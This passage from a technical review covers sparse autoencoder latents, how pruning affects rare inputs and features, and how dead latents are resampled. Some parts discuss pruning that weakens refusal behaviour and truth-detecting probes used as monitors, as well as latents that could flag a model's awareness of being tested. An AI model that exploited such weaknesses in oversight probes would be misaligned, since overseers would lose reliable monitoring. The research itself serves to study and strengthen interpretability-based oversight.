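which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $\mathbf{u}$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves room for a great deal of learning. Even when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowered the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, a latent could still reach a similarity of 0.31 with a new direction. The encoder was free to change throughout, so a latent could also learn when a feature was present. The strong results of soft-frozen dictionaries therefore don't show that random directions are enough. The fully frozen decoder is a better test of that, and it did much worse on reconstruction and editing.

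Lazy training also cannot explain every dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found some of the same latents in dictionaries trained from different seeds. Random directions would almost never match, so these latents must have moved far from their starting points. The amount of training may matter. Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors on a much smaller model.

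If directions stay near their starting points for much of training, an early importance score mostly ranks random directions by how useful they happen to be for reconstruction. That ranking could be quite stable, so some of the agreement Noël measured between dictionaries may come from their shared initial weights.

### Tuning a retention rule on these tests

An engineer might try several rules for resampling or dropping latents and adopt the one with the best sparse probing score. In the Gemma experiment, the trained dictionary scored only 0.029 higher than the frozen decoder, and the trained dictionary's score had a standard deviation of 0.026 across seeds. The difference between two reasonable rules would probably be even smaller, so the engineer might be choosing based on noise.

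Probing can also hide a bad choice of latents. If a rule drops the best latent for a concept, the probe uses the next best, much as retraining lets a pruned network compensate. Average interpretability is even less sensitive to the loss of a particular latent. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 of the 73,728 latents in each dictionary, so each latent had about a 0.3% chance of being scored. A rule that drops latents with vague descriptions will raise the average even if no other latents responded to something important.

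Engineers could adapt the shuffling test to check whether a rule selects latents well. Firing rate strongly affects a latent's importance for reconstruction, much as the layer affects a weight's score. Engineers would group latents with similar firing rates, count how many the rule keeps in each group, and then keep the same number from each group at random. If the random selection does as well, the rule only determines how many common and rare latents to keep. They should compare the two selections before any further training, and should also measure how well each detects specific properties in labelled text, since average scores can stay the same when a particular detector disappears.

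## What pruning does to rare inputs and rare features

A network can get much worse on a small group of inputs while its overall accuracy stays level, especially if it improves slightly on the rest. Researchers have found such losses in pruned image networks and language models, though not always on rare inputs. A study of dictionaries, however, suggests that pruning preserves rare features better than common ones, because rare latents from the original model were far more likely than common ones to have matches in the pruned model.

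### Images on which pruned networks change their answer

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 unpruned networks and 30 networks at each pruning level, removing the smallest weights during training. A test image is a pruning-identified exemplar at a given pruning level if the label the pruned networks predict most often differs from the one the unpruned networks predict most often. The definition doesn't use the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled data.

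They also tested whether pruning changed each class's accuracy relative to overall accuracy, using a 5% significance level. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images.

| Compression | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
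| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

The low end of this table is weak evidence. Testing 1,000 classes at the 5% level should produce about 50 significant results by chance, so 68 is not far above chance. Rounding weights to 16 bits hardly changes a network, yet it produced 2,019 exemplars, so probably about 2,000 images would change label between any two separately trained groups of networks. At 70% and 90% pruning, the counts are well above both levels.

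Some classes gained accuracy relative to the average and others lost it, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain. On CIFAR-10, no more than two of the ten classes changed significantly at any pruning level. ImageNet's classes have similar numbers of training images, so class rarity can't explain which ones lost accuracy.

To find out what the exemplars had in common, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images without telling them which were exemplars. About 44% of exemplars required distinguishing between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. Exemplars were also more likely to show several objects (59% against 40%) and to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%). Even unpruned networks correctly classified only 39.8% of the exemplars identified at 90% pruning. Some of that difficulty follows from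 how exemplars are defined, since pruned and unpruned networks disagree most easily about images that neither classifies with confidence.

The exemplars therefore mix unusual images with bad data, and the two are hard to separate. For *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021), D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues built training sets in which 20% of images were unusual and another 20% had shuffled labels. By the end of ordinary training, the network gave similarly low probabilities to the labels of both. Adding flipped and cropped versions of the images during training separated the two groups much better, because the network then learned the unusual images faster than the mislabelled ones. This worked best when, after the first few epochs, the researchers added such versions only for the images the network was least sure about. Latents that very rarely fire pose the same problem, since some are failures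 and others represent rare features.

Text classifiers show a similar pattern. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, applied eight pruning methods to two kinds of language model. They found pruning-identified exemplars, inputs whose predicted class changes after pruning, in all but the most frequent classes, roughly in proportion to class size. These texts were longer and harder to read than average. The difficulty of an input therefore predicted whether pruning would affect it better than the frequency of its class did.

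### Why a small group can lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived a limit on how much pruning can raise the loss of one group $a$:

$$R(a) \le \lVert \mathbf{g}_a \rVert\,\lVert \Delta\boldsymbol\theta \rVert + \frac{1}{2}\lambda(H_a)\,\lVert \Delta\boldsymbol\theta \rVert^2 + \dots$$

Here $\Delta\boldsymbol\theta$ is the change that pruning makes to the weights, $\mathbf{g}_a$ is the gradient of the loss on that group, and $\lambda(H_a)$ is the largest curvature of that loss in any direction. This curvature can be high when many of the group's examples are near the boundary between classes.

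Optimal Brain Damage drops the gradient term because the average gradient is close to zero after training. But the average can be zero when the gradients of separate groups are not, provided they cancel. If one group supplies 90% of the data and another 10%, the small group's gradient must then be nine times as long as the large group's and point the opposite way. To first order, a removal that lowers the large group's loss by 0.01 raises the small group's by 0.09 and leaves the average unchanged, so a score based on the average slope would not detect the harm. Other removals would favour the small group, so cancellation can hide a large harm to that group but doesn't mean that pruning always harms it.

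Tran and colleagues tested pruning on photographs of faces labelled by ethnicity. As they removed more weights, accuracy held steady or rose for the largest group, which made up 42% of the images. Accuracy for the smallest group, which made up 7%, started lower and fell sharply.

The best-known figures on unequal harm, which need more careful reading, come from *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020). The study trained networks to tell whether the celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the false positive rate rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women, relative to unpruned networks. Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression sacrifices performance on rare attributes to preserve overall performance.

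But a false positive here is a non-blond man labeled blond, and non-blond men are common in the data. Their error rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%. Errors on blond men, the rare group, are false negatives. Unpruned networks already missed 62.7% of blond men, and pruning raised this to about 67.9%. Blond men still had by far the highest error rate, but the rate for blond women rose more in both absolute and relative terms, from 19.1% to about 26.8%.

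*Compress and Compare* (2024) found that removing 95% of a network's weights raised total errors by about a quarter for both men and women. Removing 99% raised them unevenly, by 145.5% for men and 64.9% for women. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that unpruned networks can also amplify bias, so only the change from the original network can count as harm from pruning.

### What pruned language models lose

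The clearest recent example of a hidden loss comes from questions in different languages. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

Many of the lost answers were still recoverable. When the pruned model failed to produce an answer but could still pick it from a list, the answer's first token typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. Across nine languages, pruning lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always chose its most likely next token, but the chance that at least one of ten sampled answers was correct fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Sampling helped less in some languages, recovering only 12% of the pruned model's failures in Bengali and Telugu. *Empty Shelves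 or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes a similar gap in models generally, which encode rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recall them less reliably.

Compression may reduce accuracy proportionally more on popular facts than on obscure ones. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) compared 11 compression methods on three models and divided factual questions by the popularity of their subject. Models that compression didn't ruin altogether stayed more accurate on popular subjects, but models tended to keep a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure ones. For example, if accuracy fell from 50% to 40% on popular facts and from 15% to 13% on obscure ones, a model would keep 80% of its original accuracy on the popular facts but 87% on the obscure ones. Lucky guesses could contribute to this result, since they make up more of a low score and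 pruning doesn't necessarily remove them. Wu and colleagues also found that compressed models often remained confident in answers that compression had made wrong.

Pruning can remove memorised text without worsening perplexity, the usual measure. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), researchers removed attention heads from GPT-2-XL based on how much each helped predict Wikipedia text. The pruned model reproduced fewer passages of its training data word for word, while its perplexity on Wikipedia improved from 10.08 to 9.16. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that factual recall drops more abruptly than language modelling performance as pruning increases.

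Pruning also damages safety behaviour, and a raw score can understate the damage. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed 2 of the 16 blocks of layers in Llama-3.2-1B. They scored safety by averaging how often the model refused 100 unsafe requests and how often it answered 100 harmless ones. The pruned model kept 75% of the original score, but a model that never refuses scores 50% on this test. After correction for that floor, only 39% remained. In three other small models, corrected retention ranged from 29% to 64%. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports that removing 30% of the larger Llama-2-7B-Chat with an existing method left refusal accuracy at 57.5%, while a method designed to protect refusal left it at 74.1%.

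These tests all measure what a model writes. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a model's internal activations instead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B true and false statements, recorded its activations at layer 12, and trained a simple classifier on them to tell true statements from false ones. They then removed half the model's weights with Wanda and trained a new classifier on the pruned model, which was less accurate on every set of statements. Here pruning weakened the information available to a monitor as well as the model's ability to answer.

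In Fu and colleagues' experiments, knowing which layer held the oversight-relevant feature was not enough to protect it. When they removed fewer weights from the layers that best separated true from false, the classifiers did worse than with ordinary Wanda pruning. Detection improved only when they also considered which layers had the most weights with unusually high importance scores.

### Matching latents before and after pruning

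In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó studied how pruning changes a dictionary's latents. They pruned Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, removing 20% to 60% of the weights by magnitude or with Wanda. For each version of each model, they trained three to five TopK SAEs with different seeds on activations from a middle layer. Each SAE had eight times as many latents as the activation vector has entries, and 64 latents fired on each token. They trained the SAEs on many passes over 1.5 million tokens of educational web text.

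They then compared decoder directions. A latent from the unpruned (dense) model's SAE counts as surviving if it and some latent in the pruned model's SAE are each other's nearest neighbour, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They sorted the dense model's latents into fifths by firing rate and calculated the share of each fifth that survived. The table shows some of the results, along with each model's perplexity.

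| Model and pruning | Perplexity before and after | Rarest fifth matched | Most frequent fifth matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 64 → 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 64 → 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 410 → 489 | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude, 50% | 17.7 → 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |

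In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features encode generic information that depends on heavily shared weights, while rare features depend on more specific weights that pruning is less likely to disturb together. They advise anyone who cares about particular features, such as safety-relevant ones, to check how often those features fire, because rare features are much more likely to survive.

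### Did the rare latents move at all?

A shared random seed is a simpler explanation. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference when comparing dense and pruned models. They did not state that both SAEs started from the same weights, but their match rates imply it. SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds matched on only 1.1–3.9% of latents, whereas SAEs from dense and lightly pruned models matched on 50–80%. Pruning a model should not make its SAE match the original's more closely than a second SAE trained on the original does, so the SAEs in each pair must have had something else in common, by far most likely their initial weights.

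If so, rare latents could match because they barely moved. A latent's decoder direction changes only on tokens where the latent fires, so rare latents get few updates. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the shared starting direction of a latent, and suppose that training on the two models moves it towards unrelated directions $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{u}'$, both at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$ and to each other:

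$$\mathbf{d} = c\,\mathbf{w} + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{d}' = c\,\mathbf{w} + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\mathbf{u}', \qquad \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{d}' = c^2$$

With $c = 0.85$, the similarity is 0.72, which passes the threshold even though the two latents learned nothing in common. Frequent latents move further from their starting points and lose this added similarity.

The badly damaged models fit this explanation. The pruned Gemma 3 has a perplexity of 34,020, so it hardly predicts text at all, yet 65.2% of the rarest latents still had a match. Specialised features seem unlikely to survive in such a model, but directions that had hardly changed would still match. However, resampling gives dead latents new directions, so the shared start would matter mainly for latents that kept firing often enough to avoid replacement.

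The low match rate for frequent latents is also doubtful evidence that pruning removed those features. Borobia and colleagues applied an SAE that Google had trained on the unpruned Gemma 3 to the model after Wanda had removed half its weights. The variance left unexplained rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. Gupte and colleagues also found that SAEs remain usable after compression. If nearly all the frequent directions had vanished from the activations, Google's SAE would probably have done much worse, although a few very large directions can dominate this measure. The new SAE may have learned a different set of frequent latents for similar activations.

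The shared-start explanation is an inference from published settings and match rates. Borobia and colleagues do not test it, and they take the gap between 1.1–3.9% and 50–80% as a sign that their survival rates reflect real effects of pruning. Measuring how far each latent moved from its initial direction, separately for each fifth, would settle the question, as would checking whether matched latents fire on the same tokens.

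### An ablation that may have measured something else

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving latents matter more to the model's output. They ablated the 100 latents with the closest matches and the 100 with the poorest, one at a time. For each ablation, they encoded the activation with the SAE, set the latent to zero, decoded the result and put it back into the model. They then measured the KL divergence between the original and altered next-token predictions, which is zero when the two are identical. In the dense Gemma 3, the average over 64 passages was 0.695 for well-matched latents and 0.696 for poorly matched ones. They concluded that survival does not predict causal importance.

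The procedure appears to replace the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which for this model left 36.7% of the variance unexplained. If the comparison is with the unmodified model, most of the divergence could come from this reconstruction error. Suppose the reconstruction alone causes a divergence of 0.690, a well-matched latent adds 0.004 and a poorly matched one adds 0.002. The totals, 0.694 and 0.692, would look almost identical even though the well-matched latent has twice the effect.

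The firing rates make this likely. The SAE has 9,216 latents, of which 64 fire on each token, so an average latent is active on about 0.7% of tokens. The researchers read the predictions at the last token of 64 passages, and across those 64 tokens an average latent would be active less than once. Setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing. A latent might have affected the predictions through earlier tokens, but an average divergence of 0.7 is far too large to expect from that.

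This objection is also an inference from the described method. Borobia and colleagues do not report the divergence with every latent left on, so their result cannot show whether well-matched latents matter more, less or equally. The same problem affects their suggestion that pruned Gemma models are more robust to losing single latents, because it rests on lower divergences from the same procedure. Subtracting only the latent's own contribution from the activation, as Bricken and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

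### How far the findings conflict

Even taken at face value, a high match rate for rare latents would not contradict the losses on rare inputs. Behavioural tests measure whether a model still gives the right answer, while decoder matching measures whether SAEs trained on two models contain similar directions. A pruned model can keep a direction but activate it on the wrong inputs, or no longer use it to produce an answer. The Swahili results show that information can remain available when the usual answer is wrong.

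Rarity also means different things in the two kinds of study. A photograph of a blond man is a rare input, but it may activate only common latents. The rarest fifth of latents in these dictionaries also may not be very rare. Borobia and colleagues evaluated the dictionaries on 300,000 tokens, too few to reliably estimate the firing rate of a latent that fires once per million tokens.

The evidence conflicts on what a supervisor should expect from pruning. The advice that rare safety features will probably survive depends on the matching result, which a shared seed could largely explain. Fu and colleagues' classifiers are closer to what a monitor does, and they became less accurate with pruning. But true and false statements are not rare, so neither study measures what happens to a rare feature relevant to oversight.

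The theory in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* gives a reason for caution. There the researchers avoided the seed problem by keeping one trained SAE fixed and pruning only the model. They showed that the resulting increase in reconstruction error has a limit that depends on

$$\varepsilon^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\lVert \Delta W\,\mathbf{v}_i \rVert^2$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in a layer's weights, the $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the main directions in which its inputs vary, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along each. Wanda and SparseGPT both approximately minimise this quantity, which is why they preserve SAEs better than magnitude pruning does. But a feature that appears once in a million tokens contributes almost nothing to the variance, so pruning can distort its direction badly at almost no cost to $\varepsilon^2$. The researchers note that an average score of 0.99 is compatible with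 5% of latents behaving incorrectly. Keeping the SAE fixed and testing it on labelled examples of a rare property, before and after pruning, would show whether that property's latent is among them.

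## Replacing latents that have stopped firing

Resampling changes the dictionary while it is still training, whereas pruning a language model changes the activations that the dictionary has to describe. A latent may be silent because it has learned nothing, because its feature is rare in the training text, or because its starting weights prevented it from ever firing. A rule based only on silence does not distinguish between these cases.

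### Resampling step by step

Bricken and colleagues trained each dictionary for a million steps and resampled at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. Each time, they did the following:

1. Find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the dictionary's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen activation vectors.
3. Give each vector a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
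4. For each dead latent, draw one vector with these probabilities, scale it to length 1 and use it as the new decoder direction.
5. Scale the same vector to a fifth of the average encoder length among live latents, use it as the new encoder vector, and set the latent's encoder offset to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's records for every weight and offset that has changed.

Let $L_j$ be the loss on vector $\mathbf{x}_j$, and $\bar{n}$ the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors. The selection probability and the new decoder and encoder vectors of latent $i$ are

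$$P(j) = \frac{L_j^2}{\sum_k L_k^2}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_i = \frac{\mathbf{x}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_j \rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{w}_i = 0.2\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{x}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_j \rVert}$$

Squaring the loss concentrates the draws on the worst-reconstructed vectors. If 1% of vectors have ten times the loss of the others, they get about 50% of the draws, compared with 9% if the probabilities were proportional to the loss itself.

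The short encoder vector makes the new latent fire weakly, and only on vectors similar to its seed, so it disturbs the other latents less. The optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients, and the reset clears those left from the old latent.

Each new latent is seeded with a token's whole activation vector, not just the part that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. It therefore initially points towards a mixture of all the features active on that token, including those that other latents already represent. Training then has to separate the missing feature from the rest.

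Bricken and colleagues report that resampling lowered the loss and produced more latents that were likely to be interpretable. It did better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them random new weights. But it still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge. The researchers did not run controlled experiments on each training choice, so it is unclear how much each step contributes.

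The checks are 25,000 steps apart, but each covers only the previous 12,500 steps. A new latent therefore trains for 12,500 steps before the period covered by the next check begins, which gives it some of the time that a regrown connection needs in dynamic sparse training. No dead latents are replaced after step 100,000, although 90% of the training remains.

Older dictionary-learning methods had a similar rule. In K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, if too few samples use an entry, the algorithm replaces it with the sample that the dictionary represents worst, scaled to length 1. K-SVD works through its whole training set in every round, so it can count how often each entry is used. A sparse autoencoder trains on a stream of billions of vectors, so engineers have to judge each latent from a limited part of the stream.

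### What the window can detect

Bricken and colleagues used batches of 8,192 activation vectors, so 12,500 steps cover 102.4 million vectors. If a latent fires independently on each vector with probability $p$, its chance of staying silent over $N$ vectors is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

The table compares their window with the 10 million tokens that Gao and colleagues use.

| Firing rate | Expected firings in 102.4 million | Chance of silence | Expected firings in 10 million | Chance of silence |
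|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 102 | practically zero | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 0.004% | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 36% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 0.01 | 99% |

A latent that fires at a rate of one in 100 million has about a 36% chance of looking dead at a single check. If its rate stayed the same, it would have an 83% chance of looking dead in at least one of the four checks.

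Typical latents in these dictionaries fire at least once in a million tokens, well within what the longer window can detect. A latent that has only partly learned its feature is at greater risk of being replaced. If the feature occurs once in 5 million tokens and the latent so far fires on one occurrence in 20, it fires once in 100 million tokens.

A longer window would help less than the table suggests. A latent that fires on one in 100 million vectors would fire only about 82 times in the whole training run of about 8.2 billion vectors. Even if it survived every check, it might not learn its feature well from so few examples.

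The calculation also assumes that firings are spread evenly. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million texts and shuffled them, which separates tokens from the same text. Without shuffling, a latent might fire ten times in one document and then not again for a long time. If it averaged one firing per 10 million tokens, it would have about one such burst per 100 million tokens, and its chance of not firing during the window would rise from 0.004% to 36%.

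A latent's firing rate depends on both the feature and the mix of training text. Suppose a latent for awareness of being tested fires on one token in a thousand in transcripts of model evaluations, and these transcripts make up one part in 100,000 of the training text. Its overall rate is then one in 100 million. Ten times as many transcripts would raise the rate to one in 10 million and nearly eliminate the risk of replacement. For a feature that someone has thought of in advance, adding text that contains it is more effective than lengthening the window, because it also gives the latent more examples to learn from.

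### Latents that fire but have learned nothing

The window is poor at removing useless latents. Bricken and colleagues found a group of mostly meaningless latents, the ultralow density cluster, that fire about once in 10 million tokens. That is about ten times per window, so nearly all of them pass the check. A meaningful latent that fired a tenth as often would fail the check about a third of the time.

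The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda trained a similar dictionary on another one-layer model and described the results in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper. None of the latents were dead, but more than half belonged to a cluster that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all the encoder vectors in this cluster pointed in the same direction, and 95% of its latents fired together on one input. Nanda could not interpret the direction. When he trained a dictionary whose latents had to avoid it, another cluster formed around a different direction.

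The same direction appeared with different random seeds, which Nanda took as a sign that it was a real property of the model. The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, whose results are preliminary, gives a less interesting explanation. The latents in the cluster put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are weakly active across the dataset. Because the dictionary subtracts a learned offset from its input, these neurons give the encoder a nearly constant signal. Responding negatively to that signal has the same effect as lowering the latent's encoder bias, so the latent fires less.

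According to this account, the latents never learned a useful decoder direction. Whenever one fired, the gradient pushed its activation down, until only the weights that help keep it from firing were left. Anthropic concludes that the L1 penalty was making latents stop firing before they could learn anything. This fits the earlier finding that longer training made more of the cluster stop firing. It also means that a direction can recur across seeds without representing anything useful.

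Bricken and colleagues also used each latent's encoder offset and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors to separate the cluster from interpretable latents with similar firing rates. The dot product helps because a latent that has learned a feature usually has encoder and decoder vectors that point in similar directions. Among Nanda's more frequent latents, the median cosine similarity between encoder and decoder was 0.5, while the decoder directions in the cluster looked random. Both measurements can be made without waiting for the latent to fire, so a resampling rule could use them to identify failed latents that pass the window check. The rule would first need testing on latents for known rare features, because a latent that is still learning might also have poorly matched vectors.

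### Training dead latents instead of overwriting them

In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic proposed ghost gradients as an improvement on resampling. The method computes a separate reconstruction from the dead latents and sends gradients back through it, so these latents can learn even though they contribute nothing to the ordinary reconstruction. In February, Anthropic reported a large improvement on one-layer models but little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. A bug had been applying ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. The team said it did not understand well when or why the method worked.

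The loss term that Gao and colleagues add for dead latents, called AuxK, works in a similar way. For each token, they take the dead latents with the largest values before the sparsity step, typically 512 of them, and use these to reconstruct the main dictionary's error. If $A$ is this set of latents, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\Big\lVert (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) - \sum_{i \in A} z_i \mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

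with $\alpha$ usually set to 1/32. The extra term adds about 10% to the cost of training. In tests on GPT-2 with two million latents, most of the reduction in dead latents came from combining AuxK with encoder vectors that start out parallel to the decoder directions.

AuxK has two advantages for rare features. It trains latents on the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct instead of the whole vector, and it does not erase a latent that it wrongly marks as dead. That latent's weights change only gradually, but they may still drift because the reconstruction error on most tokens is unrelated to the latent's feature.

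By April 2024, Anthropic had stopped using resampling and ghost gradients because, according to its Transformer Circuits Thread, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. The new procedure raised the sparsity penalty from zero to full strength over the first 5% of training, so that latents could learn a direction before the penalty stopped them from firing. Gao and colleagues made the same change when they trained L1-penalized dictionaries on GPT-4, and those dictionaries also had few dead latents.

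Large dictionaries can still have many dead latents. Gao and colleagues cite a 34-million-latent dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained in 2024, in which only 12 million latents were alive. They also note that larger dictionaries tend to have a higher proportion of dead latents. The decline of resampling therefore shows that engineers found better ways to keep latents alive in some dictionaries, but not that they solved the problem at every size.

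A low death rate is also weak evidence of which features a dictionary has learned. Latents in the ultralow density cluster count as alive, as do several latents that split one common feature between them. Engineers who stop resampling avoid erasing rare latents by mistake, but they still need to check that the latents they keep detect the features they want.

### Latents that are dead from the start

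The L1 penalty is not the only cause of death. Simon and colleagues worked out how a constant offset in the activations can kill a latent before training begins. Let $\boldsymbol\mu$ be the average activation vector and $\mathbf{w}_i$ the encoder vector of latent $i$. With all learned offsets at zero, the latent's value before the sparsity step is

$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol\mu + \mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol\mu)$$

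The first term is the same for every token, and the second depends on the token's content. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large entry adds about 10 to a latent's input on every token, so the latent fires on almost all of them, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the latent never fires.

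Simon and colleagues measure how strongly the offset dominates with a severity ratio:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \boldsymbol\mu \rVert}{\lVert \boldsymbol\sigma \rVert}$$

Here $\boldsymbol\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each entry across tokens. If the varying part is roughly Gaussian, the expected share of latents whose values are negative on every one of $N$ tokens is

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

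where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ depends only on $N$. For 100,000 tokens $C$ is about 4.26, so the formula gives almost no dead latents at $\gamma = 1$, 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$. The share cannot exceed 50%, since about half of randomly initialised latents point along the offset rather than against it.

TopK dictionaries can lose far more latents, because a latent fires only if its value is positive and among the $k$ largest. When the offset dominates, the same $k$ latents fire on every token. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, up to 99.2% would be dead.

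Simon and colleagues compared the ratio with death rates at initialisation in 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. The Spearman correlation was 0.82 for latents whose values were always negative and 0.89 for latents that never ranked high enough to fire. Within ESM3, a protein model, death rates ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones, with the same dictionary settings.

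Some of these latents revive during training. A latent that never ranked among the top $k$ can start to fire when its competitors shrink, which happened within about 200,000 steps in simulations with $\gamma = 20$. A latent whose values are always negative can recover only if the dictionary's shared offset $\mathbf{b}$ learns to subtract the average activation. When Simon and colleagues froze $\mathbf{b}$, these latents never recovered.

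The shared offset $\mathbf{b}$ learns slowly when it starts far from the average activation. Live latents also learn to reconstruct that average, which removes much of the error that would otherwise move $\mathbf{b}$ towards it. At $\gamma = 5$ or below, $\mathbf{b}$ covered about 99% of the distance within 200,000 steps. At $\gamma = 30$ or above, it had covered only 50–70% after two million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

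AuxK does little for latents whose values are always negative. It applies ReLU to them before computing their reconstruction, so they still get no gradient. As live latents shrink and free places in the top $k$, some of them fall below zero and die. AuxK mainly helps to keep these latents above zero, but it does not rescue latents that started below zero.

Mean-centring the activations from the start, by subtracting their average, removes the cause. At initialisation it lowered the share of dead latents from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It adds no computation during training, since engineers can set $\mathbf{b}$ to the centre of the data before the first step.

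The latents that centring kept active learned useful features. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one latent could detect reliably in ESM3. With 8,192 latents, centring raised the count from 73 to 127. A centred dictionary with only 2,048 latents detected 100. Permanently dropping inactive latents would therefore reduce the dictionary's capacity unnecessarily.

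Replacing them by resampling would not necessarily help either. If a dictionary's inputs are uncentred, each seed vector consists of the same average plus its own variation, so two randomly chosen seeds have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1 + \gamma^2}$$

At $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, that is 0.996. The new latents would be nearly identical and respond mostly to the constant offset. Simon and colleagues did not test this, but the calculation suggests that engineers should centre the data before they resample.

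This cause of death probably matters less for language models. Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries without dead latents on every language model they tried, and GPT-2's ratio is below 1. Bricken and colleagues started $\mathbf{b}$ at the centre of their data, as did Gao and colleagues, so the dead latents in both studies must have had other causes. Bricken and colleagues list several, including a high learning rate, small batches, repeated data and long training. Low-rank activations are another cause. In Evo1, a genomic model, 4 of 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variance, and about 58% of latents were dead after training even with centring. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction eliminated these dead latents.

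### Recycling neurons in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from rewards, also replace inactive units during training. They have compared several criteria for choosing which ones. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score neuron $i$ by its average absolute activation relative to its layer. With $h_i(x)$ for its activation on input $x$ and $H$ for the number of neurons in the layer, the score is

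$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_x |h_k(x)|}$$

ReDo periodically finds neurons whose activity score is below a threshold, usually 0.1, gives them new random incoming weights, and sets their outgoing weights to zero. Recycling a completely inactive neuron this way does not change the network's output. Bricken and colleagues keep every decoder direction at length 1, so they could not set a latent's outgoing weights to zero. Instead, they gave it a short encoder vector to limit the disturbance.

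Several checks support ReDo's choice of neurons. Neurons that became dormant generally stayed dormant, and removing them did not affect the agent's performance. When Sokar and colleagues recycled random neurons or the most active ones at the same rate, performance collapsed. The choice of neurons clearly mattered here, whereas scores computed before training did no better than random selection within each layer.

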